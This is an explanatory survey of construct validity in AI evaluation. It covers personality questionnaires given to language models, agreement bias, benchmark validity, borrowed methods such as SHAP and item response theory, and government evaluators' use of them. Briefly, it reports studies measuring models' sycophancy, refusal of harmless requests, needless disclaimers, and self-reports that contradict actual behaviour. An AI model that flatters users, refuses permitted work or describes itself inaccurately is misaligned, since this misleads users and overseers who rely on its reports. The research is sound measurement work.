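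In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called a trait like extraversion a construct. They argued that its meaning comes from its relationships with other things, which together form a nomological network. For example, psychologists expect extraverts to feel more positive emotion and to become leaders more often. If scores on a new questionnaire show both relationships, that is evidence that it measures extraversion. If they don't, something is wrong with either the questionnaire or the theory.

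Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence of construct validity:

- Content validity: the questions cover every important part of the concept. One common questionnaire divides extraversion into sociability, assertiveness and energy, so a test that asked only about parties would be incomplete.
- Convergent validity: scores correlate with other measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity: scores do not correlate too strongly with measures of different constructs. If a new test of "smartness" ranks people exactly as intelligence tests do, it measures nothing new.
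- Predictive validity: scores predict something outside the test, such as who will become the leader of a group.

A test also has to be reliable, meaning it gives consistent results. But a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. If a questionnaire mainly picks up a habit of ticking "agree", people with that habit will get high scores every time, whatever trait it is meant to measure.

### Four levels between a concept and a number

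*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas into research on algorithmic fairness. Its seven components of construct validity are the four above, face validity (whether a measure looks plausible), hypothesis validity (whether its results support what researchers already believe about the concept) and consequential validity (what happens when people use it). *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) applied the scheme to a measure of the gender stereotypes that search rankings convey, and compared that measure with other fairness metrics to assess its convergent validity.

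*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier (2001). The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to observable things. The measurement instruments are the procedures for observing them, such as guidelines for human annotators, and the measurements are the results.

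Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The table lists it beside Vig and colleagues' study of gender stereotyping in GPT-2, which did not use the framework but fits it.

| Level | Demeaning text | Gender stereotyping in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Every understanding of what demeans any social group | Every understanding of gender stereotyping |
| Systematized concept | How often a text likens women, people over 40 or people with disabilities to animals, objects or diseases | How strongly a profession changes the model's preference between "he" and "she" |
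| Measurement instruments | Annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up the counts | 17 sentence templates, 169 professions and a ratio of two probabilities |
| Measurements | A count for each text | A he-to-she ratio of 0.14 after "The nurse said that" |

The levels separate disagreements about the definition from disagreements about the procedure. A critic who says that stereotypes also concern competence and temperament is objecting to the systematized concept, and more templates would not answer her. If she says the templates are unnatural sentences, she is objecting to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues want researchers to write out the definition before they build anything. Otherwise the choices are left implicit in code and scoring rules, where people without technical training, including members of the groups concerned, cannot easily dispute them.

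Researchers then have to check the results for validity. For demeaning text, a colleague might notice that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs. For GPT-2, the evidence of convergent validity is weak. If the Winobias sentences and the professions dataset both measured one tendency to stereotype, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. But among the five trained versions, the distilled one had the smallest total effect on Winobias and the second largest on the professions. The professions figures are averages of unstable ratios, so the mismatch may come from how the effect was measured rather than from the concept.

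Validity also depends on what a measure is used for. A measure that is valid for comparing two versions of a chatbot may not be valid for deciding whether either is safe to use in a school, and Wallach and colleagues advise checking validity again for each new use.

### What 445 benchmarks report about their own validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark makers do this work. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

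| What the paper included | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the concept | 78.2% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8 percent were for concepts whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. This is not a fault in itself, because a definition at least tells readers which meaning the authors chose. The 53.4 percent figure is generous, because the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as an author's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better. These percentages are also approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

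Many benchmarks reuse existing material, including human exams. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are hard for language models. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, so a model may lose marks for formatting even when it understands the problem.

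### The case for personality questionnaires

Researchers can give a model a test that psychologists have already validated on people instead of designing a new one. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made a thorough case for this in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They tested 18 models on the Big Five, the traits that personality researchers study most: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

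Psychologists validate a questionnaire on many people, so Serapio-García and colleagues needed many respondents from each model. They created 1,250 by combining 50 short biographies, containing lines such as "I like to remodel homes", with five ways of introducing a question and five ways of presenting the answer options. Each simulated respondent completed the 300-item IPIP-NEO questionnaire, the 44-item BFI questionnaire, and 11 tests of related matters such as aggression and creativity. The researchers gave the model each item separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

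To test convergent validity, they correlated each trait's score on one personality questionnaire with its score on a second. To test discriminant validity, they calculated how far this correlation exceeded the correlations between different traits, and required a gap of at least 0.40.

| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Gap over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B, base | 0.05 | −0.24 |
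| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Base models, which have no training in following instructions, failed every such check, while large instruction-trained models did well on most of them. For Flan-PaLM 62B, the reliability measures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Scores also correlated with scores on other tests much as they do in people. For example, simulated respondents with higher openness scored higher on creativity, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.84 in the larger instruction-trained PaLM and Llama 2 models.

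Serapio-García and colleagues could also set a trait to one of nine levels by putting adjectives such as "extremely talkative" in the prompt. In 11 of 12 models, the requested levels and the resulting scores had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. They tested some of the models further and found that the prompts also changed the social media posts those models wrote. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports similar support from two GPT and two Llama models. Llama 2 failed the check for convergent validity, and the other three models passed every check.

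These results are strong evidence that a large model can play a character consistently, but much weaker evidence that it has a personality of its own, because the differences between respondents came from the prompts. Nearly all the related tests were also questionnaires that the same model answered, so a model that had learned from text which statements go together could produce the expected correlations without behaving accordingly elsewhere. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, limits the claim to some models "under specific prompting configurations".

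A model that plays a character well may be enough for researchers who want it to stand in for survey respondents. For that use, *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) requires the simulated answers to reproduce both the correlations among a questionnaire's items and the links between the Big Five and characteristics such as grit, self-esteem and procrastination. This standard is demanding because a prompt can move average trait scores in the right direction without achieving either.

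### Agreeing with an item and its reverse

Anyone who compares a model's score with a person's assumes measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the trait in the same way in both populations. If x is a set of answers, w is the level of the trait and v is the population, the condition is

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w),

where F is the distribution of answers. Once the level of the trait is known, the population makes no further difference. If equally extraverted people in Boston and San Francisco tend to answer differently, the test is not invariant, and a difference between the cities' average scores might not reflect a difference in extraversion. The mathematics questions that became harder or easier in translation, described in the previous section, violate the same condition.

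Personality questionnaires mix forward-keyed items, where agreement means more of the trait ("I am extraverted"), with reverse-keyed items, where agreement means less of it ("I am introverted"). This provides a simple check of consistency, because a person who agrees with one usually disagrees with the other. Before adding up the scores, researchers flip the answers to reverse-keyed items, so that 5 on a five-point scale becomes 1.

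*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) defines agree bias as the average score on forward items minus the average flipped score on reverse items. Someone who answered 5 to everything would have a bias of 5 − 1 = 4, because a 5 on a reverse item flips to 1. The average bias was close to zero among about a million people who had taken a 50-item test online. The bias was 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which is extremely unusual for a person. GPT-4's bias of 0.6 was higher than that of 89 percent of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

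Next, Sühr and colleagues gave the models 100 biographies and a 60-item questionnaire. In people, the answers vary along five fairly separate dimensions, one for each trait. None of the three models reproduced this structure. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, was still between 0.70 and 0.94, which many researchers would accept. They argue that alpha has no meaning when the answers don't fit the assumed structure.

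Human answers also fall short of the conventional standards of fit when the statistical model has only the five traits, which complicates the comparison between people and language models. The human answers come close to those standards once the statistical model also includes narrower subscales and a general tendency to agree. For the language models' answers, the software could not find a solution for that version. The formal test of invariance requires two populations that each fit the same structure, so Sühr and colleagues had no basis for running it.

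All three models are now old, and Sühr and colleagues suggested that Google's PaLM models might simply have been better at simulating people. More recent studies have tested many more models.

### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 instruction-trained models with 20,993 people on the same 300-item questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues had used. They treated each model as one respondent and gave it no biography. Their measurement model is

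answer = midpoint + k × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise,

where k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. The bias is a tendency towards one end of the scale, whatever the item is about. The table shows two invented respondents on a five-point scale of neuroticism, with a midpoint of 3.

| | Anxious, no bias | Average, tends to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | 4 | 3 |
| Bias | 0 | 1 |
| Answer to "I worry about things" | 4 | 4 |
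| Answer to "I keep my cool" | 2 | 4 |

Forward items alone can't distinguish the two respondents. If the test also includes reversed items, half the difference between a respondent's forward and reversed answers gives the trait's distance from the midpoint, which is 1 for the anxious respondent and 0 for the other. The average of the two answers, minus 3, gives the bias.

The same reasoning applies to a whole population. The correlation between respondents' averages on forward items and their averages on reverse items will be negative if they differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, and the other four traits showed the same contrast. If ρ is the correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation due to trait and bias together. Across the five traits, that is 9 to 16 percent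 for people and 81 to 90 percent for models.

These shares depend on how much the trait varies as well as on the size of the bias. People differ widely in neuroticism, but if developers train their models towards similar characters, even a moderate bias will account for most of the differences between models. A share of 80 or 90 percent therefore means that a ranking of models by neuroticism mostly reflects bias, not that bias determines that percentage of a model's answers.

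Bias can also create an illusion of reliability. Cronbach's alpha depends on the number of items, n, and the average correlation between them, r. In its standardized form, it is

α = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks, including tests of willingness to take risks. On those with few or no reverse items, the models' average correlation between items was 0.61, enough to give a ten-item scale an alpha of 0.94. As the share of reverse items approached half, the average correlation fell to around zero. Across all 29, the share of reverse items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 for people. The pattern held under all ten ways of presenting the questions and in both smaller and larger models, and difficulty with words such as "not" did not explain it.

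Someone could make a model look calm or anxious by choosing which test items to use. A model that tends to agree would score high on neuroticism if given only forward items and low if given only reverse items. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between these scores is twice the normalised bias. More capable models had smaller gaps, but the gaps were substantial even for leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

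The cause is unclear. Training that rewards agreement with users would push all the models in one direction, but some leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models lack stable dispositions or human questionnaires are the wrong way to find them. Many items, such as "I like to go to parties", assume the respondent has a body or a social life.

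Their findings do not contradict those of Serapio-García and colleagues. The 300-item questionnaire has nearly as many reverse items as forward ones, so a habit of agreeing could not by itself have produced reliabilities above 0.90, and the simulated respondents' answers must have depended on the content of the items. Serapio-García and colleagues compared characters played by a single model, while the other study compared models that were not playing characters. A developer who wants to know whether her new model is more neurotic than the last one needs the second kind of comparison.

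*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models made up only 3 percent of the total variance in scores, which fits the idea that traits vary little between models. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, so the questionnaire lacked discriminant validity. Comparisons of base and instruction-trained versions suggested that alignment training moves scores towards socially desirable traits. The original items also failed a content validity check, though items adapted for language models could pass it.

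### Attitude tests and actual behaviour

A questionnaire with odd statistical properties might still be useful if its scores predicted what a model does. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, 2026) examined this using tests of sexism, racism and morality on 17 models. They measured reliability by varying the items and prompts. They assessed validity by checking whether the tests correlated with one another as theory predicts, and whether scores matched the models' behaviour in practical tasks.

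Reliability was moderate, but the scores did not match behaviour. Some correlations were negative, meaning that models with less sexist or racist questionnaire scores tended to behave worse. This matters more for attitude tests than for personality tests, because a company might cite a low sexism score as evidence that its model is fit for screening job applicants.

### Whether to stop using human tests

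*Stop evaluating AI with human tests, develop principled, AI-specific tests instead* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that treating AI scores on human psychological tests as measurements of human traits is an "ontological error". Psychologists calibrated the tests on people, so a score may not mean the same thing for an AI system. The argument extends to exams and to benchmarks presented as measures of intelligence.

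High correlations with other benchmarks do not show that a benchmark measures intelligence. If the others do not measure intelligence, agreeing with them is evidence that the new one does not either. All of them might instead reflect the amount of computation and data used in training. To show that a benchmark measures intelligence in the human sense, its makers would have to show that its scores relate to other things as human intelligence does. They do not need this evidence if they claim only that the benchmark ranks models on a set of tasks, which is often enough for a developer.

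*AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang et al., 2025), from the same conference a year earlier, defends psychometric methods of estimating a model's ability. The two positions sound opposed but are compatible, because someone can use those methods on a test written for models and still refuse to give a model a human personality questionnaire. The real disagreement is over whether existing tests can be made valid for models, and some evidence supports two ways of doing this.

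One alternative to giving models human tests is to build a test with models as the reference population. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about language model behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. He gave each item to 25 models 30 times and derived five traits from their answers. The traits were highly reliable, with alphas of at least 0.93, and did not match the Big Five.

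Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. People rated a sample of 300, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Questionnaire and human ratings | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
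| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Human raters and AI judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the questionnaire scores predicted almost none of that behaviour. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below average on guardedness in the questionnaire but slightly above average with human raters. With only 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise, and the one for verbosity could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. The upper limit for the average correlation is 0.18, so a strong overall relationship is unlikely. Writing the items for models fixed the problem with vocabulary, but the answers were still not informative about behaviour.

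The choice of judge can hide this failure. For responsiveness, the questionnaire had a correlation of 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so a developer who validated it only against AI judges would have concluded that it worked. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant, and Contreras did not correct for multiple tests.

The other approach is to judge a test by its predictions, regardless of whether models have personalities. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) partly takes this approach by testing only whether questionnaires produce reproducible profiles that differ between models. But reproducibility is too low a standard, since Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are reproducible too.

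Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, judged tests by how well they predict behaviour. They suspected that earlier studies had failed partly because the Big Five are too broad. Even in people, a Big Five trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while a stated intention to do a specific thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47 on average. They therefore compared general items, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", with items about the task at hand, such as an intention to flip cards carefully in a card game.

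They tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, under about 54 combinations of settings and prompts. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific items had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, while the Big Five had almost none. For implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, so a model was more likely to give stereotyped answers under the settings in which it had reported a stronger intention to avoid them. Correlations also varied between models, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

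When a model answers the questionnaire and performs the task in the same conversation, its answers are still in its context, so it may only be staying consistent with them. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and task in separate conversations, which is closer to how people use models. The relationship between answers and behaviour partly persisted for implicit bias and honesty, where behaviour was fairly stable between conversations, but it collapsed for sycophancy. Assigning the models a persona made their questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations, but did not bring their behaviour into line with those answers.

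## How reviewers and researchers received borrowed methods and outside contributors

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has published the reviews of papers it accepted. They record what specialists thought of SHAP in 2017 and of mediation analysis in 2020, before researchers had tested either method on a large scale. The conference did not publish reviews of the papers it rejected in those years, so the published reviews would not show whether reviewers turned down other borrowed methods.

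### The 2017 reviews of SHAP

All three reviewers praised the theory that Lundberg and Lee took from economics. The first wrote that most other ways of explaining predictions were ad hoc, and welcomed one with a sound framework. Reviewers also had practical reasons for approval, such as Kernel SHAP's efficiency. DeepLIFT's developers had used an early version of the paper to justify improvements to their own method.

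The same reviewer also found mistakes, including one in Max SHAP, an algorithm for parts of a network that output the largest of their inputs. Suppose the inputs a and b are 10 and 6, and their reference values are 9 and 0. With both at their reference values, the output is 9. Changing a to 10 raises the output to 10, but changing b to 6 never affects it, because a is always at least 9. The correct SHAP values are therefore 1 for a and 0 for b, but the algorithm gave b a value of 3.

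Another problem was the proof for Kernel SHAP, which relied partly on a computer check. The reviewer expected the code to compare the coefficients of the two formulas, which would have covered every model with a given number of features. Instead, the code compared the formulas' results for one model, and some of it was missing.

The reviewer called the claim that SHAP gives superior explanations "contentious", and argued that Lundberg and Lee had picked examples that favoured it. The reviewer's counterexample was an image filter that outputs zero unless it finds a close match for a pattern. If the filter outputs zero for random noise, a person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP could still give positive scores to the pixels that happen to resemble the pattern and negative scores to the rest. Létoffé and colleagues later based much of their criticism on a similar mismatch between Shapley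 values and what people mean by importance.

After Lundberg and Lee responded, one reviewer wrote that they had corrected the issues. The second reviewer thought local accuracy might be too restrictive a requirement, and both of the others wanted more on how much computation the method required. The reviewers checked the mathematics more closely than the choice of value function, and none of them questioned the assumption that features are independent, which became one of the main objections to SHAP within three years.

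### The 2020 reviews of mediation analysis

The first of four reviewers of Vig and colleagues' paper found the method principled but objected that the paper did not state its assumptions. Besides the absence of unmeasured confounding, the reviewer wanted it to mention standard conditions such as consistency, which links the outcome observed under a treatment to the outcome used to define the effect. The reviewer also warned that residual connections, which carry information past a network's parts, could violate the confounding assumption. After reading the response, the reviewer raised the score and recommended a clear acceptance.

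The reviewer was right to worry about residual connections, but the problem they cause is interaction effects, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured in 2026, rather than confounding. Confounding is usually the first thing to check in studies of people, but networks need a different list of checks, which nobody had written in 2020.

The meta-review of Vig and colleagues' paper, which summarises the case for acceptance, called the use of mediation analysis "novel and interesting" and did not mention the missing assumptions. The second reviewer asked whether the findings would help anyone design a better model or remove its bias. Another pointed out that the prompts tested only professions, although verbs such as "cry" can also carry gender stereotypes. The fourth reviewer mentioned interactions between neurons, but only to say that measuring them all would take too much computation.

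### Who carried the methods over

No reviewer of either paper objected that its method came from another discipline. However, the people who submitted the papers were mostly insiders.

| Import | Researchers | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Lundberg and Lee | Computer science at the University of Washington; Lee also in genome sciences |
| Influence functions | Koh and Liang | Computer science at Stanford |
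| Mediation analysis | Vig and colleagues | Mostly language and machine-learning research, with one statistician, Daniel Nevo of Tel Aviv University |
| Difference-in-differences | Lesci and colleagues | Computer science at Cambridge and ETH Zürich |
| Personality questionnaires | Serapio-García and colleagues | Google and the University of Cambridge, including psychologists |

In three of these cases, computer scientists adapted a method from another field's literature. Lesci and colleagues, for example, followed a 2021 paper by the econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna. The other two teams combined computer scientists with researchers from other fields. This grouping is based on researchers' departments, which are a rough guide because someone in computer science may have trained in economics or statistics.

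Insiders know which quantities a model's developers record and which experiments are affordable, but they may miss relevant work in the other field, as Lundberg and Lee nearly did with the econometricians' version of their minimisation problem.

### How often language researchers cite other fields

In *We are Who We Cite* (2023), Wahle, Ruas and colleagues examined 3.1 million citations made by about 77,000 papers on natural language processing. Computer science received 81.8 percent of them, linguistics 7.6 percent, mathematics 2.8 percent, psychology 2.6 percent and sociology 1.0 percent. Computer science's share rose from about 54 percent in 1990 to 83 percent in 2020.

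The share of NLP papers' citations that go to other NLP papers also rose, from 5 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2000 and 40 percent in 2020. Some increase was likely as a young field built up its own literature, and by 2022 the share had only reached the average for all fields. The low share of NLP citations that go to psychology is more unusual. It is 5 percentage points below the average across 23 fields, although that average includes psychologists citing psychology.

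To summarise the spread of citations, Wahle and colleagues used the index

diversity = 1 − Σ p(f)²,

where p(f) is the share of citations that go to field f. If every citation goes to one field, the index is 0, and if two fields receive half each, it is 0.5. For citations made by NLP papers, the index fell by 0.18, or about 30 percent, between 1980 and 2020, while the average for all fields rose by 0.08. The paper's abstract gives a larger fall, from 0.58 to 0.31, but the 0.31 in the main text describes the fields that cite NLP, not the fields it cites.

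Before 2000, the most cited NLP papers tended to draw on a wider range of fields than the rest, but in the 2010s they drew on a narrower range. This could affect newcomers, who often learn what a paper should look like from famous examples.

These counts are limited evidence of how often methods are borrowed. The software that assigned papers to fields was right 86 percent of the time, and the sample covers only papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP conferences. More importantly, a paper may borrow a method while citing only a few works from the field it came from. Lesci and colleagues based the core of their design on one econometrics paper, and most of their other references could still be to computer science.

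Other parts of AI may be more open than NLP to work from outside disciplines. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) scored five subfields on the range of disciplines they cite. Machine learning averaged about 1.9, and the other four were close to 1.5. SHAP and influence functions both entered AI through machine-learning conferences, so the figures for NLP may understate how receptive those conferences were.

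*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) found no significant change over a decade in the share of papers written only by computer scientists. Just 8 percent of those papers centred on a societal question. Papers with social scientists or humanists among the authors had the largest share of sentences about societal matters, at about 21 percent.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) identified several recurring ways in which AI researchers misapply psychological theories. Their study, *The Incomplete Bridge*, covered 1,006 papers about language models from leading AI conferences and journals, and the 2,544 psychology publications those papers cite.

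Wahle and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which most NLP researchers said their field should make more use of insights from other fields, but tended to believe that their colleagues did not care about this.

### Complaints from both sides

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), two computer scientists and a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, argued in *Explainable AI* that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves instead of for users. They tested this on a reading list that a workshop on explainable AI had collected from its community, and judged 17 of the papers to be on topic. According to their text, four of these cited relevant social science and one built a method on it, though their table implies that five cited it. Of the 14 papers that presented something to evaluate, only four had tested it with data from human behaviour.

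They described this as a light scan, and the sample is too small to support a percentage for the field. In a longer survey, Tim Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, made the general claim that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. (He is not the Miller who wrote about error bars for benchmarks.)

Miller and colleagues also wanted AI researchers to borrow findings from psychology and philosophy. One is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. For example, someone who asks why Mr. Jones opened the window may be wondering why he didn't turn on the air conditioning. "Because he was hot" is then a poor answer, since the heat would explain either action. People also tend to give one or two causes instead of a complete list, and to prefer simple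 explanations even when a more complicated one is more likely to be true.

A Shapley explanation lacks the first two properties because it compares a prediction with an average, which may not be the alternative the user has in mind, and gives every input feature a share of the difference. But findings about everyday explanations also need testing on AI explanations, since participants in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study were less confident when a few features dominated.

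Borrowers can also import a theory that researchers in its home field have already replaced. Miller and colleagues point out that AI papers still cited a 1948 account of explanation as logical deduction and a 1967 theory that people identify causes by noticing what varies together. Researchers on human explanation had found serious problems with both and replaced them. Vig and colleagues avoided a similar mistake by choosing Pearl's definitions of mediation over the 1986 regression procedure.

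Psychologists have since made related complaints about research on language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) objects that researchers claim to measure models' personality or moral reasoning without first establishing that their tests are valid. It argues that researchers who use a model as a tool, for example to write test material, only need an output such as "I am anxious" to serve that purpose, but those who treat the output as evidence about the model have to show that it measures anxiety. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), philosophers argue that researchers who study models' internal parts underestimate what philosophy could contribute, while acknowledging that some of these researchers have begun to take philosophical questions seriously.

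Published complaints that outside critics ignore the needs of engineers are harder to find. The closest is the pragmatic position of Neel Nanda and colleagues, who would judge interpretability methods by their results. The second reviewer of the paper by Vig and colleagues also asked about usefulness, but of an imported method rather than a critique. Miller and colleagues concede part of the practical objection. They do not expect AI researchers to master all of the several hundred social science articles on explanation, which were written for a different audience, and they do not ask for an experiment with human subjects in every paper.

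Some critics offer a workable alternative. Bilodeau and colleagues advise changing a feature and rerunning the model, and Lin and Liu ask researchers to state their assumptions. Both are easy to do. *Stop evaluating AI with human tests* makes a demand that is harder to meet. It calls for tests designed for AI, but the questionnaire that Contreras wrote for language models barely predicted their behaviour. A developer who accepts the criticism may therefore have no better questionnaire to use. The lack of one is a reason to observe behaviour directly, but it does not make the human tests valid.

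### Two communities studying the same models

Some of the sharpest complaints came from within AI. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two groups separately came to study the insides of language models. NLP researchers began in about 2016, held their first dedicated workshop in 2018 and had a track at the field's main conference by 2020. The other group grew out of research on image models. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, and researchers following his approach turned to language models in 2021.

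Many people in the second group came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They had often taken up the subject because they worried that AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed.

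When the newcomers began submitting papers to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old tools. Yonatan Belinkov, one of Vig's co-authors, wrote that one prominent paper had failed to engage with about five years of earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the reading lists in popular tutorials often began in 2021 or 2022.

Researchers can lose track of where a method came from, as happened with activation patching. Nanda's guide to the field credited the technique to Meng and colleagues in 2022, but Vig and colleagues and a separate team led by Atticus Geiger had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Someone who learns patching without this history may not learn why restoring and removing the same part of a network can give different results.

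The use of null models has a similar history. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that probes in poorly designed experiments could appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and simpler probes. In 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* was still arguing for comparisons with random networks.

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with much of the field's popularity. They say others adopted its label because students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and charities had given millions of dollars for it. By 2024, the two groups were sharing speakers at meetings, although the newcomers still rarely submitted to the specialised NLP workshops.

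*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) is more optimistic, saying that the dispute led to a productive dialogue in which both sides reconsidered their methods. It also reports that academics have not widely adopted the term "mechanistic", whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe found that NLP researchers were increasingly embracing it. Both works describe a community's culture, and neither measures how often the groups now cite each other.

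### Prizes, position papers and official use

Koh and Liang's work on influence functions won the 2017 Best Paper Award at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. The difference-in-differences study of memorisation won a Best Paper Award at ACL 2024, the main NLP conference, according to the announcement of a Cambridge talk by Lesci (2024). The ACL awards policy also includes a category for papers that contribute to both NLP and another field.

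These prizes show that methods borrowed from another field could win recognition, at least when computer scientists presented them. They are weaker evidence that the methods were reliable. Three years after Koh and Liang's award, Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates could be badly wrong for deep networks.

ICML has also accepted position papers on both sides of the debate over human tests. In one, Wallach and colleagues argue that a wider range of people should help decide what an evaluation measures. One of their examples is memorisation, which researchers may define in a way that does not match what matters for copyright. Lesci and colleagues give copyright as a reason to study memorisation, but their method can detect a small rise in a text's probability even if the model never reproduces the text. A lawyer could comment on that definition without knowing any econometrics.

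Researchers at AI companies have worked on several of the borrowed methods, including error bars at Anthropic and integrated gradients at Google. Publishing work on a method does not show that a company relies on it when deciding whether to release a model. There is clearer evidence that government evaluators use such methods officially.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses item response theory to combine benchmarks. In spring 2026, CAISI used a method inspired by the theory to estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that model's overall capabilities close to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. The assessment, whose scale follows the Elo convention, also used item response theory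 to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on a cybersecurity benchmark from a subset of the tasks. By December 2026, the evaluator appeared on NIST's website as CAISSI.

Reporting results as a lag in months avoids Lewis's objection about the size of a unit, but the lag still depends on which benchmarks the evaluator includes and how the statistical model combines them.

NIST has recommended another borrowed method, generalised linear mixed models, which treat a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population and estimate their difficulty along with the AI models' abilities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) describes the method as established in other fields but "not commonly employed among AI evaluators". NIST distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, a difference that a single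 percentage can hide. Two AI models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

In NIST's tests on 22 language models, mixed models gave narrower confidence intervals for the wider population than simple averages did. They require more assumptions but provide ways to check some of them. The estimated difficulties showed that the questions the benchmark's writers had labelled hard were often not the ones that were hard for the language models. The labels may have been wrong, or different things may be hard for people and language models.

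Official use has begun while researchers are still testing whether the tools suit AI data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that psychometricians developed the standard software for human exams, which usually have many more test-takers and far fewer questions than AI benchmarks. AI models' abilities may also cluster instead of spreading evenly around an average. Two of the researchers, Han Jiang and Ziang Xiao, had also worked on the study of how AI researchers misapply psychology.
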